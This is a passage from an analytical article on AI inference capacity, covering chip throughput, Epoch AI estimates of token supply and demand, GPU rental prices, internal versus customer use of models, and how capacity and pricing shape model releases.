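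NVIDIA's figures provide another test of Nesov's argument. On AgentX, a GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-GPU H200 server with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, V4 Pro's weights take up 800 GB and fit in the H200 server's 1.1 TB of memory, but Kimi K3's take up 1.4 TB and do not. As the argument predicts, the GB300's advantage increases sharply when the weights no longer fit. However, these are the seller's best cases, and the GB300 is also a newer chip.

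Very large models would still be expensive to serve on larger domains. By one estimate in the discussion under Nesov's post, a 2028 model with 240 trillion parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active, might cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, mostly because of the arithmetic for its active parameters. Companies could still have to limit use of such a model through its price.

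### Growth in the world's inference capacity

A company that cannot serve a model widely today may be able to do so a year later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch combined chip sales data with its Inference Performance Index. These rates imply that each unit of 8-bit computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year before. Agentic workloads reread long KV caches, so they gain more than other workloads from chips with larger and faster memory.

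If the fleet in the opening example grew 4.6-fold, it could serve 92 trillion tokens a day with the expensive new model, almost as many as it first served with the old one. With 2.6-fold growth, it could serve only 52 trillion. This assumes that the fleet improves as fast as the world's chips and that demand does not rise.

Demand has been rising faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These GPUs made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

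The researchers calculated how long arithmetic and memory access take in prefill and decode, and let work on the two phases overlap. They assumed speculative decoding and at least 35 tokens a second for each user. They then corrected the theory using 111 test runs from InferenceX. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

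| Input tokens per request, with 1,000 output tokens | World output, in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The same chips generate 40 times as many output tokens for short requests as for the longest ones. A shift from chatbots to agents can therefore use up capacity even if the number of users stays the same.

Epoch estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. These estimates are too uncertain to date a shortage. If every request were long, the highest estimate of demand would already be eight times supply, and the lowest would reach supply in about ten months, or 14 if supply grew 4.6-fold a year. If every request were short, demand would overtake supply in about 18 months on the highest estimate and in more than four years on the lowest.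 Epoch also didn't know how large the models behind current demand were, and smaller models would need fewer chips.

Rental prices are a more current check, because unsold servers should push them down. The evidence from late November 2026 is mixed. EconoTimes reported that rents rose 4.7 per cent for the B200 and fell 5.7 per cent for the newer B300. A B200 still rented for more than five times what SemiAnalysis estimated it cost to own and run, a gap that would be hard to sustain if many B200s were idle. Anthropic had also just paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute.

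Epoch expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. But Anthropic cut the price of its top model in November. Better hardware and software may have lowered its costs, or competition may have forced the cut, so the lower price alone doesn't prove that capacity had become plentiful.

### Internal use against public access

A company's own staff also compete with customers for a new model. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, the group would have produced about 158 billion tokens. At GPT-5.5's price, that output would cost about $4.8 million.

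One such project has little effect on public access. The agents would have generated 500,000 tokens a second, a thousandth of Epoch's lowest estimate of world capacity. They may have used a model that costs more to run than Kimi K2.6, but the run lasted less than four days.

Everyday internal use could matter much more. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If internal use started at 1 per cent of a company's inference capacity and doubled monthly while capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about 30 per cent after six months. Growth that fast cannot last long, and managers eventually have to decide how much capacity goes to their researchers and how much to their customers.

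Training and serving probably compete most for hardware when a new type arrives. Nesov points out that the first racks are too few to serve a flagship model to all users but enough for reinforcement learning on the next model. A company can therefore gain more by using them internally at first. Customers get the larger model only when the company has enough racks to serve it, although they may benefit earlier if researchers use the larger model to train a smaller one.

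### Capacity, safety and commercial choice

A company short of chips rarely has reason to withhold a model completely, because it can raise the price until demand matches supply. OpenAI did this for developers with GPT-4.5, and Anthropic let API customers buy as much of Fable 5 as they were willing to pay for. Subscribers who pay a flat fee face waiting times and usage limits instead. Safety concerns and government orders can block access at any price, as they did for most potential users of Mythos Preview in April and for everyone in June.

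Where there is clear evidence that limited capacity delayed a model, the delay was also short. GPT-4.5 reached Plus subscribers about a week late. The general public waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class while Anthropic worked on safeguards, and then lost access for 19 days because of the export controls. Capacity may have mattered more for models that companies made smaller from the start or never announced, but outsiders cannot measure those delays.

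Commercial choice is hard to separate from capacity, because a company short of chips uses them for whatever is worth most to it. If GPT-4.5 needed 15 times as many GPUs as GPT-4o and was priced 15 times as high, both models would earn the same per GPU when fully used. But a copy of GPT-4.5 spread over 120 GPUs would need many users to fill its batches. With a tenth of the users it could handle, it would earn only a tenth as much per GPU. Low demand at a high price can therefore make a large model unprofitable even when the company has enough chips to run it.

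People who cannot afford a new flagship often get similar abilities from a cheaper model soon afterwards. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on almost every test the company reported for both. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, compared with 32.4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.1 cost $50 when it came out ten weeks earlier.
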